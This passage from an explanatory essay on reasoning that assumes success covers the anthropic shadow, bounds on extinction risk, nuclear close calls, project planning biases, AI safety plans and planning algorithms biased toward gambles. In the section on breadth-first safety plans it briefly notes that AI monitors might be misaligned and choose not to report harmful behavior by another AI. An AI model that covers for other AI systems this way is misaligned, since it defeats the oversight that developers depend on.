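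Thomas prefers to start from the rule that people who know who they are and where they are in history should normally match their beliefs to the chances they know. The 70 billionth person knows that the chance of early extinction is 50%, so they should be 50% confident that it will happen. The same rule supports his treatment of the volcano. Someone who accepts self-sampling can still reject this rule, but on most of these approaches survival is evidence of a lower risk.

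### What Earth's late formation shows

Some researchers have tried to estimate risks by methods that would work even if the anthropic shadow were real. Tegmark and Bostrom (2005), in *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?*, began with objects whose destruction wouldn't have prevented us from existing. Nothing has turned any planet from Mercury to Neptune into a black hole in the last 4.6 billion years. We would know if something had, because we could still detect the planet's gravity. Many stars more than ten billion years old also survive.

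This test doesn't work for vacuum decay, which would spread at the speed of light, so we couldn't see it destroy another star before it destroyed us. Tegmark and Bostrom therefore used the date of Earth's formation, about 9.1 billion years after the Big Bang.

If vacuum decay happens at a constant rate, with an average wait of $\tau$ years, the chance that a region of space survives for $t$ years is $e^{-t/\tau}$. When $\tau$ is short, almost all observers should live on planets that formed early, because few regions last long enough for observers to appear on later planets. If $\tau$ is one billion years, a region is about 150 times as likely to last until observers appear on a planet that formed five billion years before Earth as it is to last until they appear on Earth.

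Tegmark and Bostrom combined this formula with an estimate of how many habitable planets formed at each date. They found that a planet with observers would have less than a 5% chance of forming as late as Earth if $\tau$ were under 2.5 billion years, and less than a 0.1% chance if $\tau$ were under 1.1 billion years. They concluded that the risk is at most about one in a billion per year. Natural collisions should trigger such disasters at least 1,000 times as often as accelerators would, so they put the risk from accelerators below one in a trillion per year.

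In *Planetary catastrophe risks cannot generally be inferred from the Earth's formation date*, the physicist Adrian Kent found an error in the first version of the argument. An asteroid can destroy a planet only after the planet forms. If that risk is constant, planets that form early and planets that form late have the same chance of lasting until observers appear, so Earth's formation date is not evidence about the risk. Tegmark and Bostrom thanked Kent in their revised paper, where they apply the argument from Earth's formation date to vacuum decay, which could destroy a region before any planet formed there.

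Kent also objected to the figure for accelerators. Under sufficiently cautious assumptions, natural collisions might be only ten times as dangerous as the experiments, which would raise the limit a hundredfold. He doubted that even one in a trillion was reassuring when the possible loss included all future generations.

Thomas thinks the detour was unnecessary. The universe has lasted 13.7 billion years without vacuum decay reaching us, and we can use that fact directly. If the average wait for vacuum decay were under 4.5 billion years, the chance of lasting this long would be below 5%. This limit is stricter than Tegmark and Bostrom's 2.5 billion years because they set aside some of the evidence to avoid a bias that Thomas thinks doesn't exist.

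### Two hundred thousand years without extinction

In *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019) estimated how likely nature is to wipe out humanity. They based their estimate on *Homo sapiens* having survived for at least 200,000 years, rather than on a list of dangers, so it covers unknown natural dangers as well as known ones.

If the yearly extinction rate is $\mu$, the chance of surviving $t$ years is $e^{-\mu t}$. Humanity would have had only a 10% chance of lasting 200,000 years at a rate of one in 87,000 per year, and about a one in a million chance at a rate of one in 14,000. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues therefore think the natural risk is probably below the first rate and almost certainly below the second. If we count from the origin of the genus *Homo*, about two million years ago, the risk is probably below one in 870,000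 per year.

They then asked how far a selection effect could distort these figures. People can date fossils only after they have developed language, writing and science. If that takes a long time, any species that studies its own past will find a long past, however dangerous its world is.

In their simplest model, the ability to study the past arrives by chance, with the same probability each year. Even if that probability is extremely small, the one in 14,000 limit changes by a factor of only about 1.2, because species in very dangerous worlds rarely last long, so the few that develop science mostly do so early. If extinction typically came after 1,000 years, a typical species of scientists would look back on a history of about 1,000 years, not 200,000.

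The limit fails if science always takes a fixed time to develop, such as 200,000 years, because every species of scientists would then have survived at least that long, whatever the risk. Two of the other models come close to this result if early science is almost impossible.

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues find this implausible. If one species in 10,000 died out each year, a species would have about a one in 485 million chance of lasting 200,000 years. (They give one in 200 million, but their formula gives the lower chance.) To believe we were that lucky, we would have to think a species was even less likely to develop science early. Yet people in parts of Africa were making art and advanced tools up to 164,000 years ago, over 100,000 years before such behavior became widespread in Europe and western Asia.

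They also checked evidence that depends much less on human survival. The fossil record suggests that a typical mammal species has at most about a one in 550,000 chance of going extinct in a given year, and *Homo erectus* lasted more than 1.7 million years. Earth has had 18 mass extinctions in 541 million years, or about one every 30 million years. These figures all fit the limits of one in 14,000 and one in 87,000.

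Thomas would accept the original limits even if science took a fixed time to develop. We learned from fossils that humans needed a long time to develop science, and we also know that they survived that long. Their survival is evidence of a low extinction rate, even if nobody could have studied the fossils had humans died out sooner.

People who still believe in the anthropic shadow don't have to expect a natural disaster soon. Turchin (2022), in *A Pin and a Balloon*, accepts the shadow but thinks that in most plausible cases it shortens Earth's habitable future by a factor of 10 to 100, which leaves at least millions of years. He worries more that a natural catastrophe may be overdue and that a small human action could trigger it.

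These limits apply only to dangers that have stayed the same or declined. Our ancestors' survival is no evidence about the danger from weapons they didn't have. President Kennedy put the chance of nuclear war during the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962 at between one in three and one in two. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues point out that if even 0.1% of nuclear wars would cause extinction, the risk of extinction that year was more than four times their highest limit for natural causes.

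### Nuclear close calls

People who claim that survival shows nothing often cite Cold War events such as the Cuban Missile Crisis, or the night in 1983 when the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov waited for more evidence instead of treating a false alarm as an American attack. If either had ended in extinction, we wouldn't be here to count it as a close call.

But most nuclear wars would have left many people alive to describe them. *Extinction of the human species* points out that to cause extinction, a catastrophe would have to kill virtually everyone in every environment where humans live, and leave any survivors unable to sustain themselves or reproduce. One critic of the claim estimated that no nuclear incident in the Cold War would have killed more than a quarter of humanity. Even if this is too optimistic, extinction would have been an unusual result.

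Suppose a crisis had a 50% chance of leading to nuclear war, and a war had a 0.1% chance of causing extinction. Then $Q$ in the formula for the shadow is 0.999, and almost exactly 50% of histories with observers still include a war. If nuclear wars had been that likely, survivors would usually remember one.

A defender of the claim can answer that a war would also leave fewer people to observe its results. If a war killed a quarter of people, the 50% chance would look like 43%, and if it killed half, it would look like 33%. These corrections are modest even for someone who accepts the shadow completely. Only a war that killed about 90% of people would produce the 5.5-fold underestimate in the volcano example.

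The lack of a nuclear war is evidence that the risk was lower than it might have been, but it isn't strong enough to show that the risk was small. The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in 1949. If the chance of nuclear war had been 5% a year since then, the world would have had only about a 2% chance of reaching 2026 without one. If it had been 1% a year, the chance would have been 46%. The record is therefore strong evidence against a 5% annual risk but hardly any evidence against a 1% risk, which is still high enough to make a war more likely than not within 70 years.

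A single crisis provides even less evidence. Someone who thought the Cuban Missile Crisis was equally likely to have had a 50% or a 5% chance of causing war should now favor the lower figure by only 1.9 to 1. The evidence is weak because one peaceful ending is quite likely under either figure, and almost none of the weakness comes from the anthropic shadow.

Close calls can tell us more when we look at how each one ended. One list of nuclear close calls has 42 entries. If they had all been equally dangerous and independent, and each had more than about a 7% chance of leading to nuclear war, the chance of avoiding nuclear war all 42 times would have been less than 5%. But the list mixes entire wars with false alarms and plane crashes, and some of the crashes could hardly have started a nuclear war. A historian who finds that one officer's decision prevented a launch has learned something that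 can't be learned from the number of close calls.

### Quantum immortality

Some people go further and assume they will keep surviving. In the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, every possible result of a quantum event happens in some branch of reality. According to the idea of quantum immortality, people can experience only the branches in which they live, so they should always expect to survive.

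An essay by James Miller and Alexey Turchin gives a strange example. Before going to sleep, you guess the tenth digit of pi, which you don't know. During the night, a quantum process flips seven coins. You wake up only if your guess was right or all seven coins land heads. Otherwise, you die.

Your guess has a 10% chance of being right, and the coins have a one in 128 chance of all landing heads. Together they give you about a 10.7% chance of waking up. If you do wake up, you should be about 93% sure that you guessed correctly. But if you are certain tonight that you will wake up, you seem able to be 93% sure already of a digit you picked at random.

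Miller and Turchin take quantum immortality seriously and consider applying the same reasoning to AI. Someone who expects AI to kill everyone might survive because they were wrong about the danger or because humanity was extremely lucky. If they are sure to survive, perhaps they can bet now that the danger is small. Miller and Turchin also discuss a "future anthropic shadow", the idea that we should expect to see events that will help us survive later, such as a war over Taiwan that slows AI development by interrupting the chip supply. *Anthropic Shadow Geopolitics* (akarlin, 2025) discusses AI and world politics in these terms, and a commenter called this kind of thinking "literal magic" under a new name.

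The calculation is sound for the person who wakes up, because waking up is evidence, but the person going to sleep doesn't have that evidence yet. If 1,000 people made random guesses and then looked up the digit before going to bed, about 100 of them would be right. Being sure of survival, which is the belief form of conditioning on success, would make the other 900 or so more confident but no more accurate.

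Quantum immortality also leads to the value form. Suppose a parent can play a quantum game that has a 10% chance of paying $1 million and otherwise kills the player. If the parent considers only the branches in which they survive, the game looks like free money. But their children will also live in the other 90% of branches, where the parent is dead. A parent who cares about their children should count those branches in full, just as they would count a 90% chance of death if there were only one world.

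The advice can be bad even for someone who cares only about their own experiences. Many accidents and illnesses leave survivors badly injured, so a guarantee of survival doesn't guarantee good health. Miller and Turchin themselves mention that a person might grow older forever without being able to die.

If many-worlds is correct, ignoring the branches where we die is harder to defend. In a single world, a parent who wins the game can say that the death never happened, but if every branch is real, nine families are bereaved for every one that gets the money.

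## Project plans and automated planners that assume success

Unlike human extinction, a late project leaves people who can look back on it, yet planners still assume that their next project will go well. In this section, success means that a plan works as intended.

### Success-oriented schedules

US government auditors call a schedule "success-oriented" if it leaves little or no time for anything to go wrong. Suppose a missile program plans three flight tests, each with a 70% chance of passing. Each failure adds six months for repairs and a retest, and the retest always passes. A success-oriented schedule includes only the three original tests. The chance that all three pass is 34%, and the average delay is 5.4 months.

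The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, has criticized such planning for decades. *Defense Acquisition* (2000) blames incentives that lead officials to start weapons programs too early, exaggerate what the weapons will do and understate their costs, schedules and risks. A later GAO review, *Defense Acquisitions*, describes pressure on programs to compete for funds by assuming optimistic delivery dates. Officials may know that the missile will probably be late but present the 34% case anyway, because an honest schedule would lose to a rival's optimistic one. Anyone who believes their schedule will overestimate the chance of on-time delivery.

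GAO explains that managers use a program's schedule to measure progress, find problems and plan spending over time. If the schedule doesn't allow for failed tests, the budget probably won't either.

Breaking Defense's *Pentagon continues to struggle with key weapons development timelines* (2026) reports that GAO found the average time to deliver a new capability had risen to over 12 years. The true average may be longer, because program officials had not updated their delivery dates to account for delays.

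### The planning fallacy

People also plan this way when they aren't competing for funding. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky described the planning fallacy in 1979. *Backward planning* defines it as underestimating how long a task will take despite knowing that similar tasks have taken longer.

Buehler, Griffin and Ross (1994), in *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"*, asked 37 psychology students when they would finish their theses. The students also predicted when they would finish if everything went as well as possible, and if everything went as poorly as possible.

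| Forecast | Average time | Students who finished by then |
|---|---|---|
| Everything goes well | 27.4 days | 11% |
| Most realistic prediction | 33.9 days | 30% |
| Everything goes poorly | 48.6 days | 49% |
| Actual result | 55.5 days | |

The students' realistic predictions were much closer to their best case than to their worst. About half of the students did worse than even their worst-case prediction, so people can still be too optimistic when asked to imagine failure.

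In other experiments, Buehler and his colleagues asked people to think aloud while predicting when they would finish a task. People mostly described how they would do it and rarely mentioned how long earlier tasks had taken. They also tended to explain their past delays in ways that made those delays seem irrelevant to the next task. They did not underestimate how long other people would take.

Remembering past delays was not enough to correct participants' optimistic bias. The bias disappeared only when they also had to connect those experiences to the task they were about to do. A planner can therefore know that most projects run late and still make a plan that doesn't allow for delays.

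### The Hiding Hand

The economist Albert Hirschman thought underestimating difficulties could be useful. In a 1967 book, he studied eleven development projects financed by the World Bank. One was a paper mill in what is now Bangladesh, built to use bamboo from nearby forests. The bamboo unexpectedly flowered and died, but the managers found other supplies and the mill survived. If the planners had foreseen the problem, they might not have built the mill.

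Hirschman argued that people underestimate their own creativity because they can't foresee ideas they haven't had yet. If they also underestimate a project's difficulties, the two mistakes roughly cancel, and they start worthwhile projects they would otherwise have rejected. He called this the Hiding Hand. In a passage quoted in Conversable Economist's *The Iron Law of Megaprojects vs. the Hiding Hand Principle* (2019), he wrote that people stuck with unexpected problems attack them "and sometimes even succeed".

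The argument depends on how often someone rescues a project by finding a creative solution. Suppose a project will cost 140, more than its planners expect, and will bring benefits of 200 with a rescue and 120 without one. It will then either gain 60 or lose 20, so starting it is a good idea only if the chance of a rescue is above 25%. Someone who studies only rescued projects will think that starting is always right.

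Bent Flyvbjerg, who studies large projects, tested Hirschman's idea on 2,062 of them in *The Fallacy of Beneficial Ignorance* (2016). He reasoned that if Hirschman was right, benefits should exceed their forecasts by more than costs exceed theirs. The data contradicted this prediction. Flyvbjerg reports that a result this strong would have less than a one in 10,000 chance of occurring if the idea were true, and he concludes that ignorance leads people to start projects they should not have started.

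In *The Principle of the Malevolent Hiding Hand*, Flyvbjerg and Sunstein (2015) named the opposite pattern, in which excessive optimism hides low benefits as well as high costs, and people commit to a bad project that nothing later rescues. They found that this pattern was common and that Hirschman's happier one was rare.

Flyvbjerg also accused Hirschman of misrepresenting his findings and of relying on a few projects that had turned out well, a form of survivorship bias. A sample of eleven projects could show that creative rescues happen, but not how often.

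Hirschman's defenders have since studied larger samples. In *Beneficial or Detrimental Ignorance*, Ika (2018) called Flyvbjerg's test a straw man because it looked only at narrow costs and benefits. A project can be late and over budget but still achieve its wider purpose. In a sample of 161 World Bank projects, Ika found that the Hiding Hand was more common than the planning fallacy.

*A Test of Hirschman's Hiding Hand Principle in World Bank-Financed Hydropower Projects* (Olasehinde-Williams and Jenkins, 2023) found Hirschman's pattern in 33% of the dams studied and the harmful version in 21%. The first group produced gains of about $11.3 billion, and the second produced losses of about $2.3 billion.

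These replies are stronger than Hirschman's original examples because they count the failures. They make it plausible that dams are often worth building despite unexpected problems. But they don't show that ignorance helped, because honest planners who knew these figures could have approved the same dams. To measure the value of ignorance, researchers would also need to know about good projects that people rejected because they foresaw the difficulties, and those are missing from Flyvbjerg's data too.

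### Putting failure back into the plan

Drug companies account for possible failure when they value a drug. They multiply the value the drug would have on the market by its chance of passing every stage of testing, and the cost of each stage by the chance that the drug gets that far. The trade group BIO has published average success rates for 2011 to 2020. The costs below are made up.

| Stage | Chance of passing | Chance of reaching the stage | Cost if reached | Expected cost |
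|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phase I trials | 52% | 100% | $20 million | $20 million |
| Phase II trials | 29% | 52% | $60 million | $31 million |
| Phase III trials | 58% | 15% | $250 million | $38 million |
| Approval | 91% | 9% | Negligible | Negligible |

Only 7.9% of drugs that enter Phase I pass every stage. If an approved drug is worth $2 billion, a drug entering Phase I has an expected value of about $157 million. Subtracting the expected costs leaves about $69 million. A company that assumed approval would subtract the full $330 million in costs from $2 billion and get $1.67 billion, about 24 times as much.

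This method works well for drugs because companies have tested thousands of them and the records include failures. But the average approval rate can mislead, since it was about 5% for cancer drugs and 24% for blood disorder drugs. A company still has to decide which past drugs resemble its own.

Reference class forecasting applies the same idea to other projects. As *Planning for the planning fallacy* explains, Kahneman and Dan Lovallo proposed finding similar projects, working out the distribution of their results and comparing the new project with that distribution. Flyvbjerg simplified this by measuring how far past projects had exceeded their budgets and adding a matching percentage to new estimates.

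For British rail projects, Flyvbjerg recommended adding 40% to the cost estimate for an even chance of staying within budget, or 57% for an 80% chance. A planned tram line in Edinburgh had a base estimate of £255 million, so these additions gave budgets of about £357 million and £400 million. The planners had allowed £320 million, including a reserve for problems.

There is some direct evidence that reference class forecasting works. Batselier and Vanhoucke compared forecasting methods using data from real projects and found it the most accurate for both cost and time. *Delusions of Success* (Voth, Moseley and Hawpe, 2022) showed how to apply it to defense schedules, using data from 116 programs. It is much harder to apply to advanced AI, because nobody has a record of past attempts to control superintelligence.

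A premortem is useful when no such record exists. The psychologist Gary Klein recommends that before starting, a team imagine that the project has already failed and write down the reasons. This encourages people to mention problems they might otherwise keep to themselves.

Klein and many others support the method with a 1989 experiment by Deborah Mitchell, J. Edward Russo and Nancy Pennington. The experiment measured how many reasons people gave and what kind, but not whether the reasons were correct. It therefore doesn't support the claim they often make, that imagining an event has already happened makes people 30% better at correctly identifying its causes.

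People gave more reasons, and more specific ones, when experimenters told them an event was certain. Whether the event was in the past or the future mattered much less. This suggests that supposing failure is certain helps people think of more ways it could happen, though not necessarily more accurate ones.

Beth Veinott, Klein and Sterling Wiggins tested the premortem more directly in 2010 by asking people to evaluate a university's plan for a flu epidemic. The premortem reduced their confidence in the plan more than other methods did, such as listing its advantages and disadvantages. That is useful if they began too confident, but the experiment didn't show that their plans became better. After a premortem, a team still has to estimate how likely each failure is.

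### Eight conditions for a safe AI

Plans for making AI safe can have the same weakness as the missile program's schedule. Michael Dickens (2026), in *We Need Breadth-First AI Safety Plans*, calls a plan "depth-first" if it relies on a chain of steps that must all work. He examined Google's plan of April 2025, which he considered the best from any leading AI company, and counted eight conditions:

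1. AI's abilities improve fairly predictably, without large jumps.
2. People have enough time to respond to new abilities.
3. Google or someone else can tell which abilities are dangerous.
4. Tests reveal those abilities when a model has them.
5. The AI that helps with alignment research is itself aligned, or people can spot its misalignment or manage without aligning it.
6. Google devotes enough computing power to alignment research.
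7. AI that is capable enough to solve alignment isn't already a threat to humanity's survival.
8. AI can solve alignment before it becomes superintelligent.

If each condition has a 90% chance of being true and they are independent, the chance that all eight are true is:

$$0.9^8 \approx 0.43$$

The plan would then be more likely to fail than to work, even though each condition on its own is probably true. Dickens says there are many more conditions, but that he kept the list short.

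*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), which sets out the plan, supports part of this count. The plan openly relies on "approximate continuity", the assumption that AI's general abilities won't jump suddenly relative to the computing power and research effort behind them. It can tolerate sudden improvements only if they are rare, not too large and confined to narrow abilities, though it doesn't assume that progress will be slow in calendar time.

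The plan also depends on testing, because Google DeepMind adds safeguards against misuse only after it identifies a dangerous ability. The company hopes that users will discover abilities its own tests miss. Shah and colleagues accept that automated research could leave people very little time to respond, so they favor safeguards that developers can add quickly.

The conditions about using AI to solve alignment are less clearly part of the plan. Shah and colleagues say that automating safety research is a way to speed it up, not their main aim. They also leave new risks from superintelligence for future work, so they don't promise that weaker AI will solve them.

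But they expect that AI will eventually have to do the vast majority of the intellectual work on AI safety. The plan will then depend on whether people can trust or check the AI doing the work, and on whether the company uses enough of that AI for safety. Google's 2025 plan seems to need the first four conditions now, and its continuation will probably need something like the other four.

Dickens's short list also leaves out the need for other leading developers to adopt similar safeguards, which Shah and colleagues consider essential. Otherwise, a criminal can use a less secure AI. The plan by Shah and colleagues covers only technical measures, and they say governance is at least as important.

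### Plans with more than one way to work

Dickens recommends "breadth-first" plans, which combine measures that depend on different conditions. Suppose three measures each have a 60% chance of working. The chance of success is about 22% if all three must work and about 94% if any one is enough.

He gives Google's plan some credit for this. Google will try to train an AI that pursues the right goals, and will also monitor it and restrict what it can do in case the training fails. If each of these two defenses had an independent 10% chance of failing, both would fail only 1% of the time.

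That independence is doubtful if other AI systems do the monitoring. Shah and colleagues warn that the monitors might also be misaligned and choose not to report harmful behavior. The same fault could then cause both defenses to fail.

Suppose there is a 20% chance of a sudden jump in AI's abilities that would defeat all three measures, and that otherwise each independently has a 75% chance of working. Each still has a 60% chance of working overall, but the chance that at least one works falls from 94% to 79%. To make a plan safer, developers need to add measures that fail for different reasons.

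The combined probability of a plan's conditions matters more than their number. A plan with three independent conditions that each have a 70% chance of being met has a 34% chance of success, which is lower than Google's 43% in the example. Dickens makes this point in a footnote, although he expects plans with fewer conditions to usually be safer.

### The multiple-stage objection

Multiplying a long list of probabilities can make almost anything seem unlikely. Eliezer Yudkowsky calls this the multiple-stage fallacy. Max Harms, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, applied his criticism to a review of a book about AI risk. The reviewer, who writes as Bentham's Bulldog, had listed five ways humanity might avoid catastrophe and estimated the chance of each, assuming that the earlier ones had failed. The chance that all five would fail was:

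$$0.9 \times 0.3 \times 0.3 \times 0.4 \times 0.8 \approx 0.026$$

The reviewer therefore put the risk of extinction or permanent loss of control from misaligned AI at 2.6%. Multiplying the probabilities makes disaster look unlikely here, while in Dickens's argument it makes a safety plan look unlikely to work.

Yudkowsky's objection has three parts. People may not change their estimates enough after supposing the earlier stages happened. They may leave out other routes to the same result. They also tend to choose moderate probabilities for each stage, so a longer list produces a lower final probability even when the extra stages add no information.

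Harms illustrates the last problem by dividing the next hundred years into single years. Someone with no particular view about 2093 might say that humanity has a 99% chance of surviving AI that year. Doing this for every year gives a 63% chance of extinction within the century. That result comes mostly from the choice of 99%, since 99.9% would give about 10%.

The objection also applies to the 43% estimate for eight steps, because the conditions are probably connected. If AI improves gradually, people are more likely to have time to respond and to recognize dangerous abilities. Suppose there is an 80% chance that conditions are favorable, in which case each step has a 98% chance of working, and a 20% chance that they are unfavorable, in which case each has a 58% chance. Each step still has a 90% chance overall, but the chance that all eight work is now:

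$$0.8 \times 0.98^8 + 0.2 \times 0.58^8 \approx 0.68$$

Once seven steps have worked, conditions are almost certainly favorable, so the eighth has a 98% chance of working instead of 90%. If all we know is that each step has a 90% chance of working, the chance that all eight work could be from 20% to 90%. It is 20% if no two steps can fail together, and 90% if the steps either all work or all fail.

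Bentham's Bulldog had anticipated the objection. He pointed out that he had assumed at every step that the earlier stages had failed, and that people also make the opposite mistake of forgetting to multiply the probabilities. Harms replied that Bentham's Bulldog had still not adjusted his estimates enough and had left out other routes to disaster.

The multiplication is correct if each probability takes account of the earlier steps, but the result is only as accurate as those probabilities. The 43% figure for Google's plan is useful for showing that eight conditions can each be likely without being nearly certain to all hold, but it isn't an estimate of the plan's actual chance of success.

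### A planner that prefers the gamble

In reinforcement learning, researchers can calculate exactly how assuming success changes a plan. In one approach, called control as inference, they assign numerical rewards to different outcomes, and a program calculates which actions would probably have led to success, assuming that success occurred. In the usual version, described in Levine's *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference* (2018), the chance of success is proportional to $e^r$, where $r$ is the reward and $e$ is about 2.718.

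Suppose a program can take a sure reward of 1 or a gamble that pays 3 with probability 0.2 and otherwise pays 0. The gamble's average reward is only 0.6. But the program compares the averages of $e^r$:

$$\text{gamble: } 0.2e^3+0.8e^0\approx 4.8 \qquad \text{sure reward: } e^1\approx 2.7$$

If both actions were equally likely before the program assumed success, it will now choose the gamble 64% of the time. The program counts the cases where the gamble pays nothing, but gives a reward of 3 about 20 times as much weight as a reward of 0.

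A probability can't be 4.8, but subtracting 3 from every reward turns the two averages into probabilities of about 0.24 and 0.14 and leaves their ratio unchanged. *Not all uncertainty is alike* (2026) likewise notes that values above one don't harm the inference.

The gamble has a 20% chance of winning, but the program conditions on success, which raises the probability it uses to $0.2e^3/4.8$, or about 83%. It therefore plans as if it could improve its luck as well as choose its action. In Levine's words, it "assumes a degree of control over the dynamics that is unrealistic".

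Levine's correction is to let the program change its choice of action but not the real probabilities of what happens next. For this example, the score it gives each action changes from the first formula to the second:

$$Q(a)=\log E[e^r \mid a] \quad\longrightarrow\quad Q(a)=E[r \mid a]$$

Here, $E$ means the average over possible outcomes. The gamble's score falls from about 1.57 to 0.6, while the sure reward's score stays at 1. The program now chooses the sure reward more often, but it still gambles 40% of the time because this method also encourages variety in its actions.

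If the rewards are ten times as large, variety matters less, and the corrected program gambles only about 2% of the time. The uncorrected program would gamble almost every time, because a larger reward makes the rare win dominate its average even more.

*Expected Free Energy-based Planning as Variational Inference* (2026) discusses programs that plan as if they had already reached a goal, which biases them toward plans that work only if unlikely events occur. To correct this, it describes an added term, based on entropy (a measure of uncertainty), that makes such a program maximize its expected reward.

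*What Type of Inference is Active Inference?* (2026) separates two corrections to active inference, a related approach in which a program chooses actions partly to learn about its surroundings. One correction makes the program plan properly, and the other changes its goals, including how much weight it gives to information. A program needs both, because giving weight to information doesn't by itself stop it from assuming good luck.

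The program's choice also depends on how success is defined. *Not all uncertainty is alike* replaces $e^r$ with a logistic curve, which levels off as rewards grow. In the example, this would give the gamble a 59% chance of success and the sure reward 73%, so the program would prefer the sure reward. But this doesn't fix the problem in general, because a curve that levels off can also make a program avoid a gamble with a higher average reward.

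### Agents that imitate lucky runs

Other programs, such as Decision Transformer, learn to assume success from past experience. Researchers train them on records of many runs to predict which action was taken, given the situation and the total reward that followed. The researchers then specify a high reward, and the program takes the action that usually came before a high reward.

Paster, McIlraith and Ba (2022), in *You Can't Count on Luck*, showed how this can fail. In their simplest test, one action always earned 1 point. Another earned 1 point half the time but lost 2.5 points on average. If the recorded players chose among the test's three actions at random, two thirds of the runs that earned exactly 1 point came from the safe action and one third from this gamble. A program that copied those runs would average:

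$$\tfrac{2}{3}(1)+\tfrac{1}{3}(-2.5)\approx -0.17$$

More data would not help, because the gamble does appear in a third of those runs, which exclude the ones where it lost. Paster and colleagues proved that, with unlimited data, such a program can reliably reach a goal only if assuming the goal is reached doesn't change the probabilities of events outside the program's control.

They then tested Decision Transformer and two alternatives in environments that involved luck. Conservative Q-Learning estimates the value of each action. Their own method, ESPER, groups past runs so that the grouping reveals nothing about luck, then replaces each run's reward with the average for its group. A lucky gamble therefore receives the same score as an unlucky one. The best average scores, where 1 is the maximum possible, were:

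| Method | Gambling test | Simplified version of the puzzle game 2048 |
|---|---|---|
| Decision Transformer | −0.02 | 0.57 |
| Conservative Q-Learning | 1.00 | 0.70 |
| ESPER | 1.00 | 0.81 |

In the game 2048, Decision Transformer did no better with five million recorded steps than with 5% of them. With more data, ESPER came closer to the reward the researchers requested. Its main weakness is that it has to learn how the environment behaves, so it may fail where that is too difficult to learn.

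Earlier tests had mostly hidden the problem because they used games and simulated robots with little randomness. If the same actions always lead to the same result, copying a successful run will produce another success. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) explains that when luck matters, asking for a high reward selects the actions most likely to produce an unusually good result, even if their average result is poor.

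This doesn't contradict Daniel Russo's proof, described earlier, that imitating success can't make performance worse. Russo explains that the proof applies when the definition of success matches what the developer wants. If the developer counts only runs above a high reward threshold as successes, the program may learn to prefer actions whose rewards vary widely.

Russo illustrates this with 100 options. One reliably yields about 0.9, while the other 99 average 0.5 but often yield close to 0 or 1. A fairly high threshold helps the program find the reliable option. If the threshold is too high, the program starts choosing volatile options and does worse than it did before training.

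A developer can avoid this by labeling each run a success with a probability proportional to its reward. In the choice between a sure reward of 1 and a 20% chance of 3, a run that earns 3 always counts as a success, one that earns 1 counts a third of the time, and one that earns 0 never counts. The gamble then succeeds 20% of the time and the sure reward 33%, so imitating successes moves the program toward the sure reward. If success instead required a reward of at least 2, only winning gambles would count, and the program would learn to gamble every time.

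Developers train language models in similar ways. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) interprets common methods of training them on human preferences as large-scale conditioning on preferred outcomes. Russo points out that luck of this kind doesn't arise while a model is only writing text, because adding the same word to the same text always gives the same result. But it can arise when a model acts in the world. For example, if developers trained an AI trader only on the runs that made the most money, it could learn to make the riskiest trades.

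## Detecting the error and recognising valid uses

It does no harm to assume success in some decisions. Success here usually means that humanity survives advanced AI and keeps control of it, but in the medical examples below it means that a patient survives.

### When the assumption is harmless

For each option, let $p$ be the chance of success, $v$ the value if it succeeds and $f$ the value if it fails. Subtracting the full value of option $b$ from that of option $a$ and rearranging gives:

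$$V(a)-V(b) = p_a(v_a-v_b) + (p_a-p_b)(v_b-f_b) + (1-p_a)(f_a-f_b)$$

Someone who conditions on success looks only at $v_a-v_b$, which appears in the first term. The second term is the change in the chance of success, multiplied by how much better success is than failure. The third term covers any difference between the options when they fail. For the developer choosing between a fast plan and a slow one, the three terms are 10, −24 and 0, which add up to −14, the same as 50 − 64.

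If both options have the same chance of success and the same value on failure, the last two terms are zero:

$$V(a)-V(b) = p\,(v_a-v_b)$$

As long as $p$ is above zero, the option that is better given success is then better overall. No weaker condition guarantees the right ranking whatever success is worth. Under such a guarantee, two options that are equally good given success must also be equally good overall, so the last two terms must cancel for every possible value of success. This happens only if the options have equal chances of success and, unless success is certain, equal values on failure.

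The ranking can still be correct without this guarantee. If the option that is better given success is also at least as likely to succeed and no worse given failure, none of these factors favours the other option.

Even when two options have the same value on failure, assuming success exaggerates how much the choice between them matters. If success has a 10% chance, an advantage of 20 given success is worth only 2 in expectation. Giving up 5 to gain that advantage is a mistake, because the 5 is lost whether or not success follows, so the two options no longer have the same value on failure.

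The model in Forethought's *Supplement* to its essay on better futures relies on this condition. It leaves out the chance that humanity survives later centuries if it survives this one, because Forethought assumes that our actions now don't change that chance and that a future cut short is worth almost nothing by comparison. Anyone who expects their work to make later centuries safer would have to include it.

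### Five tests

Most arguments don't come with a formula, so it helps to have some questions to ask of them:

1. What happens to the conclusion if we write in the failure branch and recompute?
2. Does the conclusion respond if we halve the chance of success?
3. Does success lie downstream of the choice, so that choosing differently would change who or what succeeds?
4. Which cases would be missing from the record if they had failed?
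5. How many assumptions does the argument need, and what is the product of their conditional probabilities?

Recomputing with failure included is the most direct test, but the result depends on the numbers we enter. Even with a failure column, we can still treat the chance of success as fixed, as in the student's table before her exam.

A test that needs less information is to halve the chance of success for only the recommended plan and see whether its supporters become less enthusiastic. If the fast plan's chance falls from 0.5 to 0.25, its expected value falls from 50 to 25, so supporters who are just as enthusiastic as before have probably left the chance of success out. Halving the chance for both plans would give expected values of 25 and 32, and the ranking would stay the same even if the supporters had included the chance of success correctly.

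This test doesn't show whether the original probability was right. Someone might give the fast plan a 0.9 chance because earlier releases caused no disaster. They would pass the test by accepting that halving that probability cuts the plan's value from 90 to 45, even though they had inferred the 0.9 from survivors.

### Comparing only the patients who survive

Medical researchers use the term "truncation by death" for the problem that arises when a choice affects the success being conditioned on. Herbert, Kasza and Bø (2018), in *Analysis of randomised trials with long-term follow-up*, imagine a trial of surgery for severe knee arthritis that measures pain after 12 months. Surgery raises the risk of death, especially for patients in poor health, who also tend to have more pain. If researchers compare only survivors, the surgery group is missing many of these patients, while similar patients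 remain in the other group. Surgery may then appear to reduce pain more than it does, partly because it killed patients who would have reported the most pain.

The bias can also make a good treatment look harmful. Rubin (2006), in *Causal Inference Through Potential Outcomes and Principal Stratification*, gives an invented trial that scores each survivor's quality of life after two years:

| Patients | Share | Score if treated | Score if untreated |
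|---|---|---|---|
| Live either way | 20% | 900 | 700 |
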